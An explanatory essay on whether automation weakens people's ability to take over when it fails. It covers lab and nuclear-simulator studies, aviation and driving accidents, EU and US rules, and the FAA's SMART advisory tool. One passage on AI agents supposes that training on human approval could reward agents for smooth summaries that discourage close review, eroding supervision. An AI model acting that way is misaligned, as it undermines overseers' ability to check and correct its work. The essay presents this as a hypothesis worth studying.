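The meta-analysis also examined whether some increases in automation do more harm than others. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose or carry out actions. In these, tau for normal performance rose to +0.68, while tau for return-to-manual performance fell from −0.34 to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable when automation begins to choose for them, because someone who has been choosing the actions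 will remember more about the situation when the automation stops.

The figure of −0.90 is less secure than it looks. It seems to come from just two of the six experiments, the only ones that measured return-to-manual performance. One is reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, and two of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis had worked on both experiments. Tau also measures how consistently recovery worsens with more automation, not by how much. If more automation always delays recovery by a statistically significant amount, tau is −1 whether the delay is half a second or ten minutes. An operator therefore can't use it to decide whether a crew could take over in time.

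The experiments also provide little evidence about professionals. Students took part in all but four, and one of those four used US Air Force personnel who were new to the task, so only three tested experts. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with so few experts it could have missed a large difference. None of the experiments trained participants by exposing them to an automation failure beforehand, which is a major purpose of simulators. Studies of trained crews in nuclear plant simulators have since challenged the whole pattern.

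If the boundary is real, London's controllers were on the safer side of it when the link dropped, because they chose every action themselves. An AI that recommends a course to a ship's officer is on the other side, even though the officer is free to refuse, because its recommendation begins to replace the officer's own choice. Bainbridge had already noticed that people who follow advice respond more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice at thinking. An AI that only advises therefore keeps the officer more involved than one that steers, but probably less involved than one that only shows where the storm is.

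In the meta-analysis, each step up in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk, with no safe middle level. It recommended leaving people at least part of the job of choosing and carrying out actions where being unable to return to manual work would be serious. Designers still have to weigh the daily benefits of automation against the harm from a rare bad takeover, and the benefits may well outweigh that harm for a machine that almost never fails.

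### The same argument about AI agents

All of this evidence comes from joysticks, simulators and decision aids that predate today's AI. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* sets out a more recent version of the argument, which Endsley called the "automation conundrum" in 2017. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to know what they need to and to be able to take over.

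Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as finding a bug, editing several files and running the tests. Vendors commonly ask users to supervise these agents, which means approving some of the steps and following plans, actions and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of such systems weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that supervision requires.

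This case has some evidence beyond the analogy with autopilots. Users of coding agents describe approving one request after another until they stop reading them. Research on experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also grew distant from the code they had to review, and struggled to locate and fix even simple problems. This closely resembles the classic loss of situation awareness. Other studies found that chatbot users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

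Some of the other evidence is weaker for this purpose. One study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. That may reflect how hard they were thinking, but they weren't supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that calls for more empirical research. It describes no experiment like those of Wickens and Kessel, in which some people do a task themselves, others supervise an agent doing it, and both then have to cope when the agent fails.

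The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because a developer can often stop a coding agent and spend an hour reading what it did, while a pilot cannot pause a flight. Bainbridge herself thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. The argument should therefore apply most strongly to agents whose mistakes are quick and hard to undo, such as one that deletes files or moves money before anyone has checked.

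Agents may also be worse than the machines Bainbridge knew because developers often use people's approval to train AI models. Plant controllers in the 1980s were not trained this way. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for smooth summaries that discourage a closer look, and supervision would deteriorate further. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

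They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They add that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. The first reply is stronger, but it shows only that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, and people do learn hard tasks. Better explanations from agents would help up to a point, but a supervisor who has stopped reading requests may not read explanations either.

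One proposed remedy would also provide some of the missing data. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. If some staff also did the same work by hand for part of each week, the employer could compare how well those staff and the others spot the errors and how long each group takes to fix them.

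## The case that trained crews escape this trade-off

Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that experiments on students can predict how a licensed crew will run a nuclear plant. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. In a nuclear plant, many automatic devices act at once, and nobody can fully predict how they will interact. A result from a joystick task may therefore not carry over to a control room, even in a weaker form.

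Those who make this case begin with the four experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis that did not rely on students. Recovery and situation awareness were not significantly worse with more automation in any of the four, though some did not measure both.

Endsley reads the same experiments differently. One had six participants and another had three for each degree of automation, and the results of both leaned in the direction of the lumberjack effect. A third tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). These experiments are too small to show whether professionals are immune or vulnerable to the effect.

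Professionals might well cope better because they have more practice with faults. In a study of how flight crews respond to malfunctions, the FAA found that pilots encounter them regularly in normal operations. Students in laboratory experiments usually face a fixed number of failures at random times, with nothing in the task to explain them.

### A stuck valve in a simulated plant

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews. Eight crews of three worked at Halden, Norway, in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The data are from 2002.

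Each crew worked under four conditions with a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of an operating procedure. In one condition, the crew did the steps manually. In the other three, the computer did progressively more of the work and could send signals to the plant and move on to the next step.

The crew began with a half-hour routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The right response was to close a second valve, called a block valve. Then a new fault, such as a failed cooling pump, triggered the relief system again. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the temperature would fall fast and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor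 shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again. The researchers varied which valve stuck and which fault followed.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time to the failure | Slower | No significant difference |
| Task performance during the failure | Worse | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower | No significant difference |
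| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |

To measure situation awareness, the researchers had operators rate the importance of eight plant readings after each scenario, then counted how often the ratings agreed with those of experts. Agreement rose with the degree of automation, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports only a borderline result (p = 0.05) for whether the four conditions differed at all.

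The experiment had only eight crews, which limits what the other three results can prove because it gives the experiment little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose, for illustration, that automation delays some crews more than others, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. A simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting the delay only if it averaged about 23 seconds or more. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that power may have been weak and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, and automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A large effect on this kind of task therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

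Two related experiments give weaker support to the same conclusion. In the first, on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, workload or situation awareness. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone. In the second, at Halden in 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and flagged 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses were absent. The search covered only highly automated work, so it could not show whether crews would have done better by hand.

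### Whether the study tested the right failure

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the original researchers did not plan the experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect, and that it does not work as one. Three of these four critics had worked on the meta-analysis. The experiment varied how automated the procedure system was, but that system kept working throughout, and the failure was in a valve. A proper test would have required the procedure system to become unavailable or make mistakes, such as suggesting a wrong step. A more automated procedure system that keeps working might even help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have found a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

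Endsley agrees with most of their criticisms, but she thinks the valve failure does represent many real automation failures. The automation stopped partway through a procedure because of something in the plant, and the crew had to deal with it, which is a kind of takeover. But the crews never faced the blank or misleading procedure screen that a broken or corrupted automation link would produce, so the study provides only indirect evidence about link failures.

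The critics also doubt the measure of situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, and in an emergency it matters more to know whether it is open. Endsley adds that a questionnaire at the end may measure what operators had worked out by then, not what they knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for process control, and that the usual method, freezing the simulation to ask questions, interrupts the work. That is a fair objection to the alternatives, but if no measure is well validated, the rise in situation awareness is also weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

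Every scenario included a stuck relief valve, so Endsley thinks it highly unlikely that the crews were still surprised by it after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that crews varied a great deal in when they closed the block valve, and that some never found the solution. This shows that the problem stayed hard, but a crew can handle a fault badly even when they expect it. Real failures may come years apart, and the experiment can't show how a crew would respond after that long without one.

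As automation increased, the operators themselves reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Differences between the conditions explained 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they bear most directly on the question. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and note that the lumberjack effect implies nothing about opinions. Both interpretations fit the data, but a designer should worry if licensed operators find a system hard to work with, even when their response times do not get worse.

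Jamieson and Skraaning answered the first round of criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) without softening their conclusion. The two sides argue about methods, but their more basic disagreement is over what would count as refuting the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the effect as a universal prediction that its supporters must show holds in realistic settings. Endsley takes it to mean that automation makes bad takeovers more likely, so on her reading a few studies that don't find the effect can't refute it. She also cites 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classes 58% of them as problems of situation awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that professionals can lose track of what is happening, but not how often, because nobody compiles a matching list of flights on which the crew took over smoothly.

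### Failures that hide or spread

The argument over the valve raised the question of what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson review three aviation events and argue that both very narrow and very broad definitions make predictions about human performance hard to test. Skraaning sets out their classification in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024). The examples in this table come from cases described earlier, and matching them to the categories is a matter of judgement.

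| Category | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses power, or a fault in its own hardware or programming produces bad output | The software defect in London's flight data system |
| Systemic failure | Inputs are wrong, automatic systems work against each other, or automation hides a fault elsewhere | The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, steering by estimated positions |
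| Interaction breakdown | The automation conceals its mode or activity, misleads the operators or blocks their actions | The *Royal Majesty*'s console, which looked the same after the receiver lost its signal |
| Human or organisational slip | People enter wrong settings, lack training or misunderstand the system | The Cali crew's entry of "R" for the wrong beacon |

The *Royal Majesty* accident falls into two categories, as many accidents would. Endsley criticises these overlaps and the lack of evidence that people respond differently to different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is lacking. They meant the classification to help researchers build more realistic experiments, because experiments so far have favoured simple failures. In a 2024 review of driving research, Kanaan and Donmez found only two studies that used a systemic failure.

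*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) traces how the effects of one faulty sensor spread in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle suggested a stall, software called MCAS lowered the nose for 8.5 seconds at a time, and it kept repeating this as long as the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle still seemed high. Boeing's designers expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow an existing checklist for a runaway of the trim system, which adjusts the aircraft's pitch.

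By then, the same sensor's signal was also being used to correct the captain's instruments, so they showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and an airspeed 13 knots too low. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts reported low speed and a mismatch between the two pilots' instruments. The crew had to choose between several checklists, and none of the alarms identified the sensor as the cause. The pilots' instruments did not display the sensor's signal. Van Paassen and colleagues think that a person watching it would have realised it was wrong, because it indicated a stall while the aircraft was climbing normally.

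Other failures are partial or involve several systems. On a Turkish Airlines 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic throttle cut power as if the plane were about to touch down, while the autopilot held the descent path until the plane stalled. On Qantas Flight 72, in 2008, a computer mislabeled some of the data it sent, and the resulting false values were so brief that the checks failed to filter them out. In both cases most of the automation was still running.

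### What a clean loss asks of a crew

Suppose the satellite receiver on a ship's bridge fails, an alarm sounds and the position mark vanishes from the chart. The officer knows what is missing and can start a prepared fallback procedure of taking bearings, plotting them and steering by hand. How well the officer carries it out depends on workload, practice and the time available.

Suppose instead that the receiver stays on but its positions slowly drift. The depth alarm and the autopilot use the false position, and the coast on the radar no longer lines up with the chart. The officer has to notice the mismatch, decide whether to doubt the radar or the receiver, work out which other equipment uses the receiver, and disconnect it. The officer can start the fallback procedure only after these steps, and by then the ship may have been off course for an hour.

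A crew can handle a clean loss mainly by carrying out a known procedure, but in a confusing one they must find out what is wrong before they know which procedure applies. Van Paassen and colleagues compare decoding surprising indications to debugging rather than to finding the right page in a manual. Even pilots with engineering backgrounds generally don't know exactly how each function works.

This complicates the case for trained crews. Training should help most when a failure matches a procedure they have rehearsed, as it did in London, where the protective function had turned corrupted data into a plain loss of the link. Skraaning and Jamieson wonder whether the mostly procedural training in nuclear plants prepares crews to solve the problems that systemic failures create. Their stuck valve was an intermediate case, because crews could see that the procedure had stopped but needed some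 thought to find the remedy.

Designers can't easily remove the difficulty. On older aircraft with many separate functions, one faulty sensor can set off a string of alarms. A newer, integrated system can compare several sensors and spare the crew most of those alarms, but van Paassen and colleagues warn that its actions are then harder to understand. Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. That would help the officer with the drifting receiver if the equipment can detect some sign of the drift.

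### Levels of automation as a guide for designers

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the lumberjack effect, and they also think that ranking automation by level or degree fails in real plants. Researchers have long used such rankings, hoping that designers could look up the likely effect on operators and choose accordingly.

Jamieson and Skraaning tried to measure the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from a 1998 Halden experiment, which plant experts had already classified as having high or low automation. They counted how often controllers, protective devices and automatic programs acted, how long they ran, and how much the operators did by hand. Different reasonable formulas gave different rankings, and the two researchers found that they could justify almost any classification.

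Practitioners have had similar trouble. Several airlines started with policies that ranked cockpit automation in simple levels, then dropped them because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit any such ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that using levels also distracts designers from other questions, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all.

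Their criticism of rankings is persuasive for whole plants but weaker for a single tool, whose designer can still ask whether it should display a storm, recommend a course or steer. They varied a single tool this way in their 2020 study. If nobody can rank a whole plant's automation, nobody can test whether more of it makes takeover harder, so the difficulty of ranking does not show that crews are safe.

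### What still divides the two sides

Both sides accept that automation can contribute to serious accidents, that the meta-analysis included too few professionals, and that the field needs more experiments in realistic settings. They differ over what designers should do meanwhile. Jamieson and Skraaning would tell designers that realistic studies have found no reliable effect of the degree of automation on performance, workload or situation awareness. Endsley thinks laboratory studies and accidents together provide enough evidence to act on. Wickens and colleagues are more cautious than either, and call it an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work.

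Recent work has not settled whether trained crews escape the trade-off. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments for the US nuclear regulator in which participants acted as reactor operators during simulated emergencies. In one version the computer needed the operator's consent to act, and in a more automated one it acted unless the operator objected. The more automated version sped up responses on some tasks but did not consistently reduce workload, and sometimes increased it on simpler tasks. This fits Jamieson and Skraaning's view that no general pattern holds. But earlier experiments in the same programme found that novices and operators had similar workloads on simple, rule-based tasks, after the researchers had removed some of the controls from the panels. Students may therefore be adequate stand-ins for operators in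 some routine work, though these results are little evidence about diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

New reactors may also change the job. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) predicts that they will be highly automated, and that operators will have different roles and need new kinds of information to keep their situation awareness. The 2002 crews may be a poor guide to those operators. At Halden, Skraaning and his colleagues have set up experiments on systemic failures in a simulated small modular reactor, but the experiments test operators one at a time, without crewmates who might catch a mistake. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the more direct test of giving full licensed crews different degrees of automation and then, without warning, switching it off or feeding it false data.

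## Why the AI is cut back to advice, and the case for letting it act alone

The builders of an AI that steers a ship or plans air routes must decide in advance what it will do when its link fails. It can switch itself off, keep acting within limits people set earlier, or keep running but only advise. Advice makes most sense when a capable person is present. If that person is far away, busy or asleep, there is a serious case for letting the AI act.

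### Switching off, acting within limits and advising

Switching off is the easiest option to build and the one a crew is least likely to overlook. An autopilot disconnects and sounds a warning when its sensor readings become unreliable. On Air France Flight 447, in June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at night over the Atlantic, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected as designed, but the crew then had to diagnose the problem while flying by hand.

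A system that keeps acting follows a plan that somebody approved while the link still worked. The plan may limit where the machine goes, what it does or how long it continues. For a ship that has lost its satellite position, a designer can work out a time limit from the distance to shallow water and the speed of drift. Suppose there is no shallow water within four nautical miles of the planned track, and wind and current could push the ship sideways at up to two knots. The ship would take at least two hours to drift into shallow water, so a cautious designer might let the machine steer for only one hour.

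In the advisory role, the AI keeps calculating, but its output goes to a screen instead of the rudder. The officer can still use its analysis and can ignore a recommendation that looks wrong. This takes longer than letting the AI steer, because someone has to read the advice, judge it and act on it.

### Why authority moves to the person on the spot

Suppose the AI ashore that studies the weather is also allowed to steer, and sends course changes to the ship's autopilot by satellite. At two in the morning the ship's position receiver begins to fail, and soon after, the satellite connection becomes unreliable.

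The AI's inputs are now missing or stale. It can estimate the ship's position, but the estimate gets worse every minute, and so does any course based on it.

The AI may also fail to detect that its data is out of date. It can attach a confidence figure to its advice, but that figure is usually calculated as if the inputs were correct. Suppose it calculates that a course is 98% likely to be safe if the position from the receiver is correct. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that the position is wrong, and that a course chosen from a wrong position is safe only half the time. The real chance of safety is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 88%. The risk is almost 12%, although the 98% still shown on the screen implies a risk of 2%.

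A failing link also makes the AI's commands risky. If the AI orders a turn of ten degrees to port and receives no acknowledgement, it can't tell whether the order was lost or only the reply. If it repeats the order, the ship may turn twenty degrees. Engineers can avoid this by having the AI specify a heading instead of the size of the turn, but the AI still can't tell which way the ship is pointing. The officer may also have begun to steer by hand, and a delayed order could then undo the officer's turn. Somebody has to have sole control, and it goes to the officer, who can at least see what the rudder is doing.

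The officer can also check the ship's position without the receiver, by looking for a lighthouse or taking a bearing. The AI ashore can't do this once the link fails. An AI on board with its own camera or radar could do some of these checks, which weakens this reason for limiting the AI to advice.

Finally, the law usually holds a person responsible. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, give them final authority over its operation, and let them break other rules in an emergency. A pilot can hardly carry that responsibility without being able to override the machine. But legal responsibility doesn't give anyone better information. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little control over. An officer who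 is nominally in charge but relying on a false chart could be blamed in the same way.

Most of these reasons are grounds for distrusting the AI, but they don't show that a person would do better. An officer who looks only at the electronic chart sees the same outdated position as the AI and will probably take longer to act on it. The case for moving authority to people therefore rests mainly on their having another way to check the actual situation.

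### What European and American rules require

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, classifies AI into levels by how much authority it leaves to people.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Decides and acts |
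| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | Keeps full authority |
| 2B | Decides and acts alongside the person | Supervises and can step in |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in when the system raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Has no part in the operation |

The paper gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. If an AI stopped acting when its link failed but kept giving advice, it would in effect drop from level 2 to level 1B. But the levels describe what a system's designers intend it to do, and do not by themselves require it to drop to a lower level when its data deteriorate.

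The EU's AI Act is more explicit about a person's power to intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily, particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations, so it evidently does not treat limiting an AI to advice as enough to make it safe.

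A stop button also needs a working link. If an operator ashore presses it after the satellite connection has failed, the ship carries on. The Act is less strict about such failures. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Under the article, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup plan is one way to comply but is not compulsory. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. This mechanism could run inside the machine, so it would not need a working link.

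None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities.

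The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component, a term that helps determine which AI is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the provider must intend the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient does not qualify. A provider that sells a tool purely to save fuel could probably argue that it is not a safety component, even if crews come to rely on it in storms.

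Aviation keeps its own regulators and procedures. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the new paragraphs, which require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. An airline therefore can't determine its duties directly from Article 14 of the Act.

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, engages only targets that an operator has selected. If its communications degrade or fail, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. It may finish the task it already had rather than shut down.

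The directive allows weapons that select targets themselves, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It exempts some systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, as long as an operator supervises them. In those cases, waiting for a person would defeat the weapon's purpose.

### SMART, an adviser from the start

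The FAA's new AI planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), has been limited to advice from the start. A start-up, Air Space Intelligence, won an $875 million, 12-year contract to supply it, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will become too heavy and suggest other routes or times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet issued before the launch, describes a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

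According to the news agency AP, a team at a single site near Washington studies the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which manages traffic flow across the country and relays them to controllers for consideration. For example, the FAA normally closes large rectangular blocks of airspace when thunderstorms approach. SMART is meant to show the irregular shape of the storms, and the team might then suggest sending flights through a gap. iAfrica quotes the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, as saying of the people using it, "They are the decider, they are the judge."

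Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Congress on 1 December that the agency was testing SMART with airlines to help them choose better routes before they file flight plans, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. A route chosen this way presumably reaches the controller as part of an ordinary flight plan rather than as advice the controller can accept or refuse.

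The evidence of SMART's benefits is still thin. It began work around Washington on 21 September 2026, and by 10 November, the FAA says, it had helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way around it, which is plausible but untested.

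On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 regional centres, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. The nationwide ground stop came three days later. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The manufacturer also denies any connection. No public account shows whether the team near Washington used the tool during the stop. It could hardly have helped controllers who were losing radar and radio, but it might have helped restart traffic, since the FAA lists faster recovery from congestion among its benefits.

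The FAA's separation of SMART from the controllers' own systems should keep a software fault in one from spreading to the other, but it doesn't remove every kind of dependence. If planners used SMART to send more flights through a narrow gap in a storm and SMART then failed, controllers would have to manage the flights already in the gap without its forecasts. Twenty-four House Democrats asked the FAA on 24 November what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART had an outage. A week later, a congressman asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named none, and pointed instead to a safety officer working on the project and to the separation of systems.

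People can judge advice properly only if they know something about how the tool produces it. Lawmakers said in a 9 October letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that several sources had told them frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee, was also unconvinced by assurances that controllers' procedures had not changed, because aviation unions told him they had. Duffy, the transportation secretary, has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. Controllers may well have the final word, but a recommendation from the command center probably influences them, whatever produced it.

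### How rarely anyone has recorded a demotion

Public records contain hardly any cases in which a modern AI was directing something, lost its link or its data, and then continued as an adviser. The London failure did not involve AI, the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* kept steering, and SMART started as an adviser. The idea that an AI falls back to advice therefore comes mostly from designs, rules and experience with older automation.

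Few cases of AI being demoted to advice are reported, probably in part because most AI in control rooms and cockpits only gives advice to begin with. Operators who lose confidence in a more autonomous system also tend to withdraw it altogether, because keeping it as an adviser requires a screen, someone trained to read it and a procedure prepared in advance. Some demotions may also go unreported if nothing bad follows. As a result, nobody can yet compare demotion with switching the AI off using real cases.

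### When the person knows less than the machine

Moving authority to a person can also be a mistake. Late on 1 July 2002, one controller in Zurich was directing traffic over southern Germany from two stations while technicians did maintenance on his equipment. His radar software was running in a fallback mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts, and the main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers at Karlsruhe saw that two aircraft were on a collision course but could not reach him.

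When the controller noticed the danger himself, less than a minute remained. He told the crew of one aircraft, a Tupolev, to descend. Seconds later their collision-avoidance device advised a climb, while the device in the other aircraft, a Boeing 757, advised a descent. The devices had coordinated this advice directly with each other. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, the 757's pilots followed their device, and the aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

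The controller had the authority, but he was overloaded and his equipment was degraded, while the devices were tracking the other aircraft directly. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the device if its instruction conflicts with a controller's. The devices were still advisory, since pilots had to fly the manoeuvre, but the rule removes most of the pilots' discretion. It works because the device has one narrow job and its own source of data. An AI that navigates by the same false position as everyone else should not be trusted in this way.

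The problem is worse when the pilot is remote, because losing the link to a drone means losing the camera picture, the instruments and the controls together. Reducing the drone's computer to an adviser would be pointless, since its advice could not reach the pilot. The only useful choices are to let the computer act or to have the drone come down.

A person on board may also be unable to respond. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland system took control, chose an airport near Denver, broadcast its flight plan by radio and landed. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and decided to leave the system in control. Autoland is closer to an autopilot than to a language model, but it shows that a machine can manage an entire emergency when its own sensors work and it has a prepared plan.

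### Drones that fly a route nobody is steering

Drone operators plan for a lost link before take-off. A small camera drone typically waits a few seconds for the signal to return, climbs to a height that should clear nearby obstacles, and flies back to where it started. Larger drones follow a route the crew loaded earlier, often circling at set points to give the crew time to reconnect. In American airspace, a drone can set its transponder to 7400, the code for a lost link, to alert air traffic controllers.

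Controllers care more that the drone's route is predictable than that it is the best one available at that moment, because they can't contact the drone and must move other aircraft out of its way. A drone that recalculated its route every minute might save fuel but cause far more trouble. This is a good argument for tight limits on what a machine does alone, even if it could safely do more.

A prepared route also assumes that the rest of the drone works. On 25 April 2006, the control console for a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B locked up over Arizona. The pilot switched control to a neighbouring console without first setting its levers to match. One lever was in the fuel cut-off position, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why, and he shut down the ground transmitter to make the drone begin its lost-link routine.

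That routine told the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. The drone had no engine power, so it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales without injuring anyone. The NTSB mainly found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for switching consoles. The pilot had reasonably expected the drone to do better on its own, but its routine for a broken link did not cover a stopped engine.

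The routine can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning home as planned. It entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

### Cars that stop by themselves

A car has an advantage over an aircraft because it can stop. When it can't continue its journey, it aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. In some partly automated cars, a driver must be ready to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires such a car to issue a takeover request first. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins to slow down and stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, it travels about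 360 metres in that time, so the automation must be able to keep driving while it waits.

A fully driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so it must reach a safe stop by itself. This works only if its software correctly interprets its surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. California soon suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

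Pulling over is a sensible prepared response to most crashes, but in this one it caused further injury, which shows that moving a few metres further before stopping isn't always safe. An attentive driver would have known that somebody was under the car. A remote employee might have known too, but only with the right camera view and enough time to look.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

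On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. A traffic light is a simple automation link that carries instructions from a controller to drivers. Human drivers in California must treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each car stops and takes its turn.

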